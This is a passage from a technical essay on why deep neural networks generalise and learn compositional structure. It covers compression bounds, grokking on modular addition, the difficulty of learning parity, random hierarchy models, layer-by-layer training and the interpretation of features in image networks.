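Training might still keep the weights small without an explicit penalty. In *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*, Poggio, Banburski and Liao (2019) argue that it has a similar effect, showing that for common classification losses, gradient descent has the same critical points as a version that fixes the norm of each layer's weights. This is one reason to study limits on norms, as Huang and colleagues do.

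But a small norm is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. Zhang and colleagues used a kernel method to classify MNIST's handwritten digits and compared the smallest-norm solutions that fit the training data exactly. With raw pixels, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error rate of 1.2 per cent. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 while the test error rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

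### A compact function in a large network

The best reply to the random-label experiment is that step 3 should be about the function a network has learned. A network with a million parameters can compute a simple function, just as a large computer can run a short program. The same network learns different functions from true and random labels, and perhaps only the function learned from true labels has a short description.

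Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes this precise with a theorem that is decades old. Before seeing any data, give every candidate function a weight P, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If N candidates have equal weights, ln(1/P) is ln N, the same as in the ordinary count. But the weights can be unequal. If a function that takes C bits to describe gets a weight of about 2^(−C), functions with short descriptions have strong guarantees, no matter how many other functions the network could have computed.

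For CIFAR-10, this bound gives different results for random and true labels. A list of 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, and any function that reproduces it needs at least roughly that many. The second term of the bound is then more than 1, so the bound rightly guarantees nothing. If a function that fits the true labels could be compressed to 10,000 bits, its error rate on new photographs would be at most about 26 percentage points above its training error. Wilson cites an actual bound of 16.6 per cent for a network with millions of parameters.

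Step 3 therefore holds, but in a changed form. The number of training examples needed depends on how compressible the learned function is, and a function made of a few reusable parts is one kind of compressible function. The theorem guarantees good results only when training finds such a function, and it doesn't explain why training should find one.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' results fits this reply. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, but their test error rose steadily with the proportion randomised. The networks seem to have learned a general rule from the original labels and memorised the random ones as exceptions.

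### Modular addition

A small arithmetic task allows a more direct test, because researchers can work out what function the network has learned and how the network computes it. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI found that small transformers could memorise tables of arithmetic and then, much later in training, suddenly begin to generalise. They called this "grokking". In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the mechanism for addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

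There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but did very badly on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

By then the network had learned a method based on trigonometry. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then combines the two numbers using the identities

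cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is correct. With w = 2π/113, the answer next to the correct one would score 0.998, only slightly less than the correct answer's 1. The network therefore uses several values of w and adds up the scores. With w = 80π/113, the same wrong answer scores −0.61, so the correct answer has a clearly higher total.

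This is a good example of composition and of reuse in the strict sense. Each of the four sines and cosines enters two products, and the two results contribute to the scores of all 113 possible answers. Changing the network's internal values confirms that it relies on these quantities.

The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, so the change came from the network's method, not its size. A list of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits, whereas a rule for modular addition fits in a line of code. The experiment therefore strongly supports the reply that the learned function matters more than the network's capacity.

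The trigonometric method formed gradually while the memorised answers were still in place, but accuracy rose sharply around the time those answers disappeared. Weight decay seems to have driven the change, because the trigonometric method can fit the training pairs with smaller weights.

The experiment shows that training can replace memorised answers with a compact method, but it is hard to say how often this happens in other tasks and networks. Modular addition has an exact rule and no noise, and the network had only one transformer layer. Recognising dogs in photographs has no such rule, and nobody can fully work out the method that a large image network uses.

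### Simplicity without composition

Wilson's own explanation of generalisation does not rely on composition. He argues that it is enough for a learner to be flexible and to prefer simple functions among those that fit the data, a preference he calls a soft inductive bias. A soft bias makes some functions less likely, whereas a hard bias, such as Bauer and Kohler's fixed connections, rules them out.

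His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 in one variable, with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the total penalty for x and about a million for x^20. The polynomial follows a straight line when the data lie on one, and bends only as much as it must to fit more complicated data. It can also fit pure noise exactly. It therefore behaves like Zhang and colleagues' networks, even though it has no layers and computes no intermediate results.

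Wilson also reports this behaviour in a Gaussian process, a method related to kernel machines, trained on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels. The Gaussian process fits all the training labels and generalises reasonably well, though steadily less well as the proportion of random labels rises. Methods without learned features can therefore memorise noise and still generalise, so this ability is not evidence for composition.

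Some of Zhang and colleagues' other results support the same conclusion. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, fitted exactly to the training labels, had a test error of 46 per cent on CIFAR-10, slightly better than either of their fully connected networks. When they first passed the images through 32,000 random, untrained convolutional filters, the error fell to 17 per cent, close to Inception's 14 per cent without regularisation. Much of the success on these small photographs seems to come from local filters and a good way of choosing among exact fits, without any learned hierarchy of parts.

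A preference for simplicity could also explain why larger networks often generalise better. Wilson describes evidence that larger networks, once trained, compress to a smaller size than smaller networks do. One possible reason is that simple solutions take up a growing share of the parameter settings that fit the data as networks get larger. He cites work in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a setting with a low training error. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent, which suggests that some of the preference comes from the network's design, although drawing parameters at random is practical only for very small problems.

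Saying that networks prefer simple functions explains little until we know what counts as simple for a network, because simplicity depends on how one describes functions. Under a polynomial penalty like Wilson's, the parity of 32 bits counts as extremely complicated because it is a product of 32 factors, even though a very short program can compute it.

If a simple function is one with a short program, composition is already part of the definition of simplicity, because programs are built from small operations. The two explanations are then less opposed than they first appear. Suppose again that each value is one of ten. An arbitrary table for three inputs has 1,000 entries, and so does a tree of ten two-input tables that takes 11 inputs. By the earlier count, both need about 230,000 examples, because the number of examples depends on the number of entries, whether or not the function has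 parts. Composition matters because it allows a function of 11 inputs to have only 1,000 entries instead of 10^11.

Simplicity is therefore the better explanation of step 3 in general, and composition explains why tasks with many interacting inputs can have simple solutions. Wilson himself lists representation learning among the things that set deep networks apart. His polynomial and Gaussian process have fixed features, so they can't show what a network gains by learning its own.

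### Deep learning as a search for programs

Some researchers combine the two explanations in the program-synthesis hypothesis, which is that deep learning works because training searches for short programs that explain the data. A program here is a set of simple steps that each use only a few inputs. The hypothesis is close to compositional sparsity with an added preference for short descriptions, and modular addition is its clearest example. It could also explain why networks have to memorise random labels, since no short program reproduces them.

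The idea comes from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from the 1960s that weights every possible program, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It would learn any computable pattern given enough data, but no computer can run it, and even simplified versions take exponential time. If gradient descent achieves something similar, nobody has explained how.

Supporters of the hypothesis acknowledge two large gaps. The first is that nobody has a good definition of the program inside a network. Programs are discrete, and changing one instruction can change everything a program does. But a network's weights are continuous, so they can move gradually from a setting that memorises to one that uses trigonometry, with no obvious point where one program becomes another. The outputs don't show which program a network is running either, since a complete table and the trigonometric method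 give the same answers for all 12,769 pairs. Without a definition, nobody can measure whether training tends to produce shorter programs.

The hypothesis that networks contain programs is also hard to refute. Researchers have found clean, readable programs in only a few networks, most of them small. Supporters reply that the other networks may contain programs in a form that current tools can't read. That is possible, but then failing to find a program hardly counts against the hypothesis.

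The second gap is that training may never find a short program, even when one exists and the data are enough to identify it. Suppose the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of 32 bits. There are 2^32 subsets, and the parity of each wrong one differs from the right answer on half of all inputs, so 39 random examples single out the right subset with a probability of more than 99 per cent. The program is very short, and a computer can find it almost instantly by solving simultaneous equations, but gradient descent has great trouble with parity.

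## Whether training finds the compact representation

Step 4 of the argument is that training finds a compact representation if one exists. This is false in general, and parity is not the only exception. Researchers have therefore looked for the extra property that makes a compositional function learnable. The best candidate so far is that the simple parts of the input already correlate with the final answer.

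### Compact functions that nobody can learn efficiently

The broadest negative result is the cryptographic one mentioned earlier, which rules out an efficient algorithm for learning every compositionally sparse function from examples. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proved it in 1986 for circuits of moderate size, assuming there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Danhofer and colleagues point out that the result holds however the learner represents its answer, so no network design can avoid it.

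The proof uses functions with a secret key, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A learner that could predict such a function on new inputs could also tell it apart from a random table, which the construction rules out. But the function itself is compact, and the only difficulty is finding the key. A 128-bit key allows 2^128 functions, so by the earlier counting argument, about 9,300 random examples are enough to guarantee, with 99 per cent confidence, that any key that fits them all has an error rate below 1 per cent.

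This bound applies to the hardest functions in a very large class. Danhofer and colleagues list several subclasses that efficient algorithms can learn, and nobody has shown that recognising a dog is hard in the way that breaking a cipher is. Still, the bound means that a task can satisfy the first three steps of the argument and fail the fourth.

### The gradient on random parities

Gradient descent also fails on functions that other algorithms learn easily. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, chose a random subset of d bits and trained a network to compute its parity. The network had a single hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, wide enough to compute the parity of any subset. Its accuracy fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

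The cause lies in the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes with each parameter. With squared error, the gradient is the difference of two terms. One depends only on the network. The other is the correlation between the right answers and the network's derivatives, which are the rates at which its output changes with each parameter. Only this second term depends on which subset is correct.

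The 2^d parity functions are uncorrelated with one another, so a derivative's squared correlations with them add up to at most its own average square. If these average squares total G² across all the derivatives, the squared signal about the right subset is at most G²/2^d on average. For 30 bits, that is less than a billionth of G². Estimating the gradient from a batch of B examples adds squared noise of roughly G²/B, so the signal exceeds the noise only with batches of about a billion examples, the number of possible inputs.

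The bound applies to every architecture, so adding layers does not help. But it assumes that the learner does not know the subset. Shalev-Shwartz et al. note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

It also does not quite prove that ordinary training must fail. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, call it strong support for that conclusion, but observe that the gradients on a list of individual random inputs contain enough information to reconstruct the parity function. Reconstructing it takes the right algorithm, and nobody has seen standard training do this for large random parities.

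### Two easy parts that are hard together

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to the compositional argument, because the task has two clearly separate parts. Each example consists of k small images, each containing one straight line that slopes up or down. The label is the parity of the number of downward lines. A convolutional network turns each image into a score, and a second network combines the scores.

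When the training data included the slope of each line as well as the final answer, the networks reached a good solution within 2,500 training steps. When the data included only the final answer, training worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. Yet the two parts of the task, telling an upward line from a downward one and computing the parity of three bits, are each easy on their own.

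The combination is hard because the final answer gives no information about one line's slope without the slopes of the others. Early in training, the first network's guesses about the slopes are barely better than chance. If they are right 55 per cent of the time, their correlation with the true slopes is 0.1. With two images, the final answer and the guess about one line together give an estimate of the other line's slope that also has a correlation of 0.1 with the true value. With three images the correlation drops to 0.01, and with ten it drops to one billionth.

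Even this assumes that the second network already combines the guesses correctly. At the start of training it doesn't, and it can hardly learn to from scores that are almost random. The upper layers need useful input from the lower layers, which get very little signal until the upper layers work.

The measured gradients fit this explanation. With three images, the signal-to-noise ratio in the last layer of the first network was already extremely small. The paper attributes the problem to uninformative gradients rather than the poor local solutions that researchers had worried about in the 1990s.

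### Fractals and strong depth separations

If gradient descent struggles with compositions like these, it may also struggle with the functions theorists use to show the benefits of depth. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) tested this on fractals, which repeat the same pattern at ever smaller scales.

Their main example is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n rounds, 2^n intervals remain. Points in these intervals are positive examples, and points in the gaps are negative ones. A deep network can label them correctly with ten units per layer, because each block of layers folds the two halves of the set onto each other, much as a tent map does. A shallow network needs exponentially many units.

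How well a shallow network can approximate the labels depends on which gaps contain the negative examples. If many of them lie in the large gaps from the first rounds, a small shallow network that detects only those gaps gets most examples right. If all of them lie in the tiny gaps from the last round, no small shallow network can do much better than guessing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that in this second case gradient descent also fails to train the deep network.

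The proof starts from the random weights at the beginning of training, which give the network's output a limited number of bends along the line. After 40 rounds, the remaining intervals cover less than a ten-millionth of the line, so very probably no bend falls inside any of them and the output is a straight line across each. The next round puts positive examples in the outer thirds of each interval and negative ones in the middle third. Both groups have the same average position, so any small change in the weights improves the output on one group by exactly as much as it worsens it on the other, and the gradient is zero. Random noise in training can still move the weights, but according to the paper, the error is so flat almost everywhere that training is highly unlikely to reach a good solution.

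They also trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional version of the set with five levels. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, deeper networks were more accurate and made better use of their parameters, and a wide enough network of depth five made almost no errors. As more of the negative examples moved to the finest level, the accuracy of the best depth-five network fell sharply. On the Sierpinski triangle, however, moving the examples made no difference if the network was wide enough, perhaps because five levels of that fractal are still fairly simple.

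Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that if shallow networks can't approximate a function even roughly, gradient descent can't learn it with a deep network either. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves part of this conjecture. It shows that if fairly large networks with two hidden layers can't approximate a function even slightly better than a constant guess, gradient descent makes almost no progress when training a deep network on it. This applies to a yes-or-no version of Telgarsky's sawtooth, the standard example of the benefits of depth, so gradient descent can't learn it even with a deep network that can represent it exactly.

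The theorem assumes smooth units instead of ReLUs, a fixed number of inputs, and exact gradients averaged over all possible inputs. It doesn't cover training on one example at a time, and extending it to that case would be very hard. Malach and colleagues explain that, by a theorem of Abbe and Sandon, networks trained on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. Proving that they fail on some function would therefore require unproved assumptions like those in cryptography.

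These results weaken the case for explaining deep learning by depth separations, because the most extreme separations concern functions that training probably can't find. Depth can still be useful, because the requirement is only that a shallow network do slightly better than guessing, and such a network can still make many errors. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz point out that on real tasks, shallower networks often do well and deeper ones do better.

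Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, proved that extra depth can help with training in at least one case. Their function is 1 inside a ball around the origin and 0 outside it. Gradient descent learns it to any accuracy in polynomial time, using a network with one hidden layer and a second nonlinear step at the output. Without that second step, a network needs exponential width to bring its average squared error below about 1/d^4 for d inputs. For 100 inputs this threshold is around 10^−8, ignoring constants, so the guaranteed difference in error is tiny. For another distribution of inputs, they showed that standard training of the shallower network needs exponential time to get below a fixed error. However, the hidden layer in their successful network keeps its random starting weights, so training doesn't build a new intermediate representation.

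### Staircase functions

A random parity is hard to learn because knowing part of the subset doesn't help to predict the answer at all. A staircase function removes this obstacle by including the smaller parts in the output. With inputs of 1 or −1, where parity is a product, a simple staircase function is

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + ... + x1x2...x10

Suppose these ten inputs are hidden among 1,000. Because of the first term, x1 is the only input that correlates with the output on its own, so a network can find it first. It can then find x1x2 by combining x1 with each of the other 999 inputs, and use x1x2 to find the next product. This takes ten searches among at most 1,000 candidates each. If the output were only the last term, there would be about 2.6 × 10^23 possible groups of ten, and finding some of the ten inputs would give no signal to guide the search.

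According to Danhofer and colleagues, Emmanuel Abbe and others proved in 2021 that specially designed deep networks trained layer by layer learn staircase functions in polynomial time. The natural way to compute such a function also involves reuse in the strict sense, because each product is used both in the output and to compute the next product.

### Building a random hierarchy model

Few real tasks look like a sum of products. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial task closer to language and images. Its random hierarchy model is a random grammar that expands a label into an input, like those in Favero's thesis.

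A model with three levels, eight labels and eight symbols at each level works as follows:

1. Eight symbols form 64 ordered pairs. Divide these pairs among the eight labels at random, eight to each. These are the rules for expanding a label.
2. Make rules in the same way for expanding the symbols at each of the two levels below.
3. To generate an example, pick a label and replace it with one of its eight pairs, chosen at random.
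4. Replace each of the two symbols with one of its own pairs, which gives four symbols, and then do the same again, which gives eight.

The learner gets only the final eight symbols and the label. Generating an example takes seven replacements with eight options each, so every label has 8^7 = 2,097,152 possible inputs. Together, the eight labels account for all 8^8 = 16,777,216 strings of eight symbols.

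Each pair belongs to only one parent, so anyone who knows the rules can recover the label by applying them backwards. Four lookups reduce the eight symbols to four, two more reduce them to two, and a last one gives the label. The three lookup tables have 192 entries in total. The computation is a tree, so it involves no reuse in the strict sense, but it does allow weight sharing because the same table applies at every position within a level.

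Cagnetta and his co-authors call two pairs synonyms if they have the same parent, since swapping one for the other never changes the label. A learner that has identified which pairs are synonyms can replace each pair with a single symbol, which halves the length of the input, and then repeat the process.

The labels alone are enough to find the synonyms. At any given position, two synonyms occur equally often with each label, whereas pairs with different parents usually don't, because the rules are random. For example, a label can lead to the first pair of symbols by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences of choices, spread over 64 pairs, or about eight per pair. Chance variation in a count of about eight is roughly √8, or 35 per cent of the count, and this variation distinguishes pairs with different parents.

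The training set has to be large enough to show how the first pair is related to the label. Among P examples, each combination of a first pair and a label appears about P/512 times, so the count varies randomly by a fraction of about 1/√(P/512). This fraction is 35 per cent when each combination appears about 8 times, so the learner needs about 4,096 examples.

In general, this estimate is the number of labels times m^L, where m is the number of rules per symbol and L is the number of levels. Here that means 8^3 = 512 examples for each of the eight labels. The figures for other numbers of levels, still with eight labels, symbols and rules, are:

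| Levels | Symbols in the input | Table entries | Estimated training examples for a deep network | All possible inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 192 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 32,768 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 32 | 320 | 262,144 | 7.9 × 10^28 |

The number of examples needed grows only with the cube of the input's length, which avoids the curse of dimensionality. But it still grows eightfold with each added level, while the tables grow by just 64 entries. At five levels the tables contain 960 bits, and each label supplies up to three bits, so several hundred examples might in principle be enough to determine them. Finding the rules through these correlations takes hundreds of times as many. Counting the parts to determine, as in step 3, can therefore badly underestimate how many examples training needs.

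### How trained networks learn the hierarchy

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the estimate by training convolutional networks with one more layer than the hierarchy has levels. For various numbers of labels, rules and levels, the test error fell sharply at about the predicted number of examples, and the number of symbols had no separate effect. Deep fully connected networks gave similar results, which suggests that information about which symbols belong together does not have to be built into the network.

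Networks with one hidden layer did much worse. The number of examples they needed just to bring the error down to 70 per cent of the chance level grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. These experiments covered only two-level hierarchies, whose inputs are four symbols long. For three levels, the conjecture is that a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of 8^8, or about 17 million, examples, which is every possible input.

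The most direct evidence about step 4 comes from the deep networks' internal layers. Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every pair in an input with a random synonym and measured how much each layer's values changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. When the networks were trained on few examples, the layers were highly sensitive to the swaps. At about the training set size where the test error fell, the second layer and those above it became insensitive to synonyms at the lowest level, and later layers also became insensitive to synonyms at higher levels. The networks had therefore learned intermediate representations that match the hierarchy, although the training data contained only inputs and labels.

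The networks had to change their intermediate layers to do this. In lazy training, the features of a very wide network hardly move from their random starting point. Deep networks trained this way needed exponentially many examples even when their design matched the hierarchy exactly.

Another experiment removed the correlations by using rules under which every pair occurs equally often with every label, so no single pair carries information about the label. The hierarchy was just as deep, its tables were just as small, and the networks had the same design. Yet the networks' error stayed close to chance even when they trained on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs, particularly with more than two symbols. With two labels, two symbols and two rules, this version of the task is parity.

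This is strong evidence that the existence of a compact composition is not enough for training to find it. In these experiments, training found the hierarchy only when the lowest-level parts gave some indication of the answer. Real images probably often meet this condition, since a patch of fur makes "dog" more likely than "truck" even without any knowledge of the animal's shape.

It is harder to say how well the model describes real data in other respects. With three levels and five to 15 rules per symbol, it predicts that CIFAR-10 should take about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or rules for photographs, and the predicted range is wide enough that many other models would fit as well. The random hierarchy also has no noise or ambiguity, and every part has a fixed place.

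In a simplified version with a single training step, sharing weights doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to find synonyms, because pooling the counts from all positions weakens the signal by as much as it reduces the noise. A better algorithm, which compares the frequencies for all labels at once and groups similar pairs, would need about 1,450 examples instead of 4,096, but it isn't known whether ordinary training can match this.

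### A proof for layer-by-layer training

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved the positive half of the conjecture in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They showed that a deep network can learn random hierarchy models with a polynomial number of training steps and roughly m^L examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. No one has yet proved that shallow networks need around m^(s^L) examples, where s is the number of symbols in each expansion.

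Their convolutional network has one layer for each level of the hierarchy, and training begins with the layer next to the input. In the example with eight symbols, this layer gets only the first pair in each input and learns to predict the label from it. The best prediction is a list of eight probabilities, which is the same for synonyms, so the layer maps the 64 possible pairs onto eight clusters, one for each parent symbol. A fixed random transformation then spreads out the combinations of clusters, and the next layer learns to predict the label from the first pair of parent symbols. The process repeats at each level up to the label.

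Each layer solves an ordinary regression problem with a single minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck. The method adds each higher layer only when it is time to train it, because untrained layers would only obscure the signal from the label. This avoids the deadlock in the experiment with sloping lines.

Ren and his co-authors suggest that layer-by-layer training works more generally under three conditions:

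- **Correlation.** The final answer correlates with the lower-level parts, so that the first layers can learn something before the later ones have learned anything.
- **A clean signal.** Lower layers that learn to predict the answer don't also pick up errors from the higher-level structure, which they can't represent.
- **Identifiable features.** Fitting the answer also produces lower-level features that later layers can use. In the random hierarchy model, this means that pairs with different parents lead to different label probabilities.

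They present these conditions as sufficient, not necessary. The version of the hierarchy without correlations fails the first condition, and they cite 2025 work indicating that hierarchical functions of this kind can be hard even for deep networks to learn. Malach and colleagues had already proved a lower bound on the difficulty of learning a two-stage function. The function applies a simple logic gate to each of n pairs of bits, then takes the parity of the results for an unknown subset of the pairs. A network with two hidden layers can compute it, but no efficient algorithm that relies only on approximate averages over the data can learn it.

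The theorem's assumptions remove much of the difficulty of a real task. The learner knows how many symbols each parent expands into, and the network's connections match the tree. Every symbol has the same number of rules, and no pair is ambiguous or too rare. Pairs that aren't synonyms must also differ in their label probabilities by a minimum amount. The paper verifies this for random rules only when the numbers of rules and symbols grow slowly with input length and the first symbol of each pair meets an extra condition. The most important difference from practice is that practitioners usually train all layers together. The theorem therefore proves that gradient descent can find a deep hierarchy from inputs and labels alone, but not that standard training does.

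### Backward feature correction

Training all layers together can also help when the simple and complex parts of the target are correlated. Suppose y = x + 0.1x³, where x follows a standard normal distribution. The best straight line through the data has a slope of 1.3, because the line also fits part of the cubic term. If a learner freezes this line before adding a cubic term, the slope stays at 1.3, but refitting both terms together corrects it to 1.

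Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li describe a similar effect in deep networks, which they call backward feature correction. A lower layer first learns slightly distorted features because training also fits it to structure that only higher layers can represent. Once the higher layers learn that structure, further training removes the distortion from the lower layer. Ren and colleagues note that training one layer at a time can't repair these errors, and that they may grow from layer to layer.

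Allen-Zhu and Li proved that deep residual networks can learn certain compositions of quadratic functions with the help of this mechanism. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Their proof relies on a highly specialised training algorithm, though, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs in ordinary training.

Quadratic functions also illustrate how a learner gains from recovering the intermediate features first. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) considers a function that computes ten quadratic features from 100 inputs and then a quadratic function of those ten. The result is a polynomial of degree four. A kernel method, which ignores the composition, needs on the order of 100^4 = 10^8 examples to learn it, while recovering the ten features first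 should take about 100^2.5 = 100,000. Simulations with 80 to 140 inputs agree with this estimate, but the proof depends on a recovery step that remains a conjecture. The method also replaces gradient descent with an explicit calculation for each layer.

### Labels for the simpler concepts

If the final answer gives too little information about the lower levels, another solution is to provide labels for those levels. Such labels made the task with sloping lines easy. Daniely (2026) turns this idea into a general theorem in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*.

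Daniely considers a setting where each example can have many labels, and the labels form a hierarchy that the learner doesn't know. The simplest labels, such as "curved line" or "dark region", are easy to compute from the input. Each higher-level label, such as "leaf", is a simple function of labels below it. He proves that a residual network trained layer by layer can learn all of the labels using a polynomial number of examples and training steps.

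At every stage, the network is trained to predict all the labels. The first layer succeeds only with the simplest ones. Further layers make these predictions more precise, until the next layer can use them to compute the labels one level up. The training algorithm needs no information about which labels are simple, because it learns those first.

Earlier proofs covered only functions that circuits can compute with depth logarithmic in the input size. Daniely's hierarchies can have polynomial depth. For any circuit of polynomial size, one can construct a hierarchy that includes the circuit's output as a label, even if the circuit computes a cryptographic function. This is consistent with the result of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, because their learner gets only the final outputs, while Daniely's also gets labels for the intermediate steps.

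However, the network in the theorem is much deeper than the hierarchy. With a million training examples, it needs more than 500 layers for each level of the hierarchy, even in the most favourable case.

Daniely argues that people supply such labels naturally. Nobody can write down how they recognise a car, but they can point out its wheels and windows, and these descriptions reveal parts of the method their brains use. He also suggests that the internet contains an enormous number of labels, from very simple to very complex, and that this is partly why large language models work so well.

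He supports this with a simple model in which the brain is a layered circuit and each extra label is the majority vote of a few randomly chosen neurons in one layer. With enough random labels for every layer, the task has a hierarchy that his network can learn. People therefore don't have to describe their own reasoning accurately or completely. But with 1,000 neurons per layer, inputs of 1,000 bits and votes of three neurons, the theorem requires over six million labels per layer, ignoring constants.

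The argument seems more convincing for language than for images. Text describes things at many levels of detail, but people probably can't report anything about the earliest stages of their own vision. Standard image networks also learn from a single category label for each photograph, with no labels for edges or wheels. Daniely acknowledges that his theorem requires every example to carry all the labels that apply to it, whereas a picture of a dog is usually labelled "dog" but not "animal". Correlations like those in the random hierarchy model more plausibly explain how image networks learn their lower layers.

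### Training on written intermediate steps

Language models can also get information about intermediate results from training text that spells out the steps of a solution. The model has to predict each step from the text before it, so every step provides its own error signal. A model trained on such text can also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before its answer.

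The parity of an unknown subset of 32 bits shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each training example also lists the running parity after every bit. Whenever a bit is 1, the running parity changes if the bit belongs to the subset and stays the same if it doesn't, so the learner can work out each bit separately. Each bit is 1 in about half of the examples, so 12 examples reveal the entire subset with more than 99 per cent probability.

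In 2023, Eran Malach proved a theorem about models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word). For every efficiently computable function, there is a set of training texts from which even a simple linear model of this kind can learn to approximate the function. Danhofer and colleagues show that this also follows from compositional sparsity, because a learner with training data for each constituent function can learn them one at a time.

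Ren and colleagues observe that written steps almost automatically provide a clean signal, one of the three conditions for layer-by-layer learning. When the correct intermediate result is itself a training target, training does not push the model to distort that result to fit the final answer.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable training texts exist. Someone still has to produce them, which in the parity example requires already knowing the subset. Ordinary text contains many worked solutions, but writers also skip steps they find obvious or can't put into words. Danhofer and his co-authors hypothesise that predicting one token at a time encourages models to build complex outputs from simpler pieces.

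Success with written steps is also weaker evidence for the original argument than it may appear. Under that argument, a network's layers build and reuse intermediate results without being given them. A model that writes out its steps can store those results in the text instead, so its layers only need to compute one short step at a time.

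## What image networks build and reuse

Networks that classify photographs usually learn from category labels, without written steps, so they have to develop any detectors for edges, eyes or wheels during training. Early advocates of deep networks hoped this would happen, and since 2013 researchers have had the tools to look inside trained networks and check.

### From corners to dog faces

The best-known support for this idea comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on ImageNet and then worked backwards from single features to the pixels that activated them:

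1. Run a photograph through the network, choose one strong activation in a layer, and set all the others in that layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, so the program records where that value was and puts it back there.
3. Replace negative values with zero, as the network's own units do.
4. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, which spreads each value over the positions in the layer below that contributed to it.
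5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until reaching the pixels.

The reconstruction looks like a fragment of the photograph, containing mainly the structures that activated the feature. Zeiler and Fergus made reconstructions for a random selection of features, using the nine photographs that activated each feature most strongly. Second-layer features responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer features responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Fourth-layer features responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer features responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, and dogs in various poses. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer feature seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the feature responded to grass in the background.

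They also covered parts of photographs with a grey square. Hiding a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of the correct breed, and in some positions the network's answer changed to "tennis ball" because a ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the most active fifth-layer feature responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct answer the most. A feature can therefore be very active without mattering much to the answer.

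Zeiler and Fergus looked for parts more directly in a small test on five photographs of dogs. If the network has something like an eye detector, covering the left eye should change its internal values in a similar way for every dog. They scored how much the changes differed between dogs. In the fifth layer, the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the picture. By the seventh layer, the gap had nearly disappeared, perhaps because the last layers are used more for telling breeds apart.

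All this is good evidence that later layers encode larger and more specific things, but much weaker evidence about how each layer computes its features from the layer below. A unit that responds to dog faces might combine an eye detector with a nose detector, or it might rely mostly on fur.

### Reading circuits from the weights

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) addressed this question in *Zoom In* by reading the weights of InceptionV1, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. To find out what a unit responds to, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make the unit as active as possible. Images made this way in *Feature Visualization* show local textures in InceptionV1's layer 3a, dog eyes and text in layer 4a, and wheels and houses in layer 4c.

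Once we know what two connected units respond to, we can interpret the weight between them. If one responds to wheels and a later one to cars, a positive weight means a wheel counts as evidence for a car. In a layer with 5 by 5 filters, 25 weights connect each pair of features. Arranged in a grid, these weights show where the earlier feature has to appear.

The most thoroughly checked example is a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. They get most of their input from detectors for simpler curves and lines in the previous layer. The positive weights form a curve, and at each point along it the unit adds up evidence for a small curve running in the right direction. Weights from detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. To test this interpretation, the researchers set all the weights by hand in the same pattern and got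 units that behaved much like the originals.

Later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces all take input from the curve detectors, which is reuse in the strict sense.

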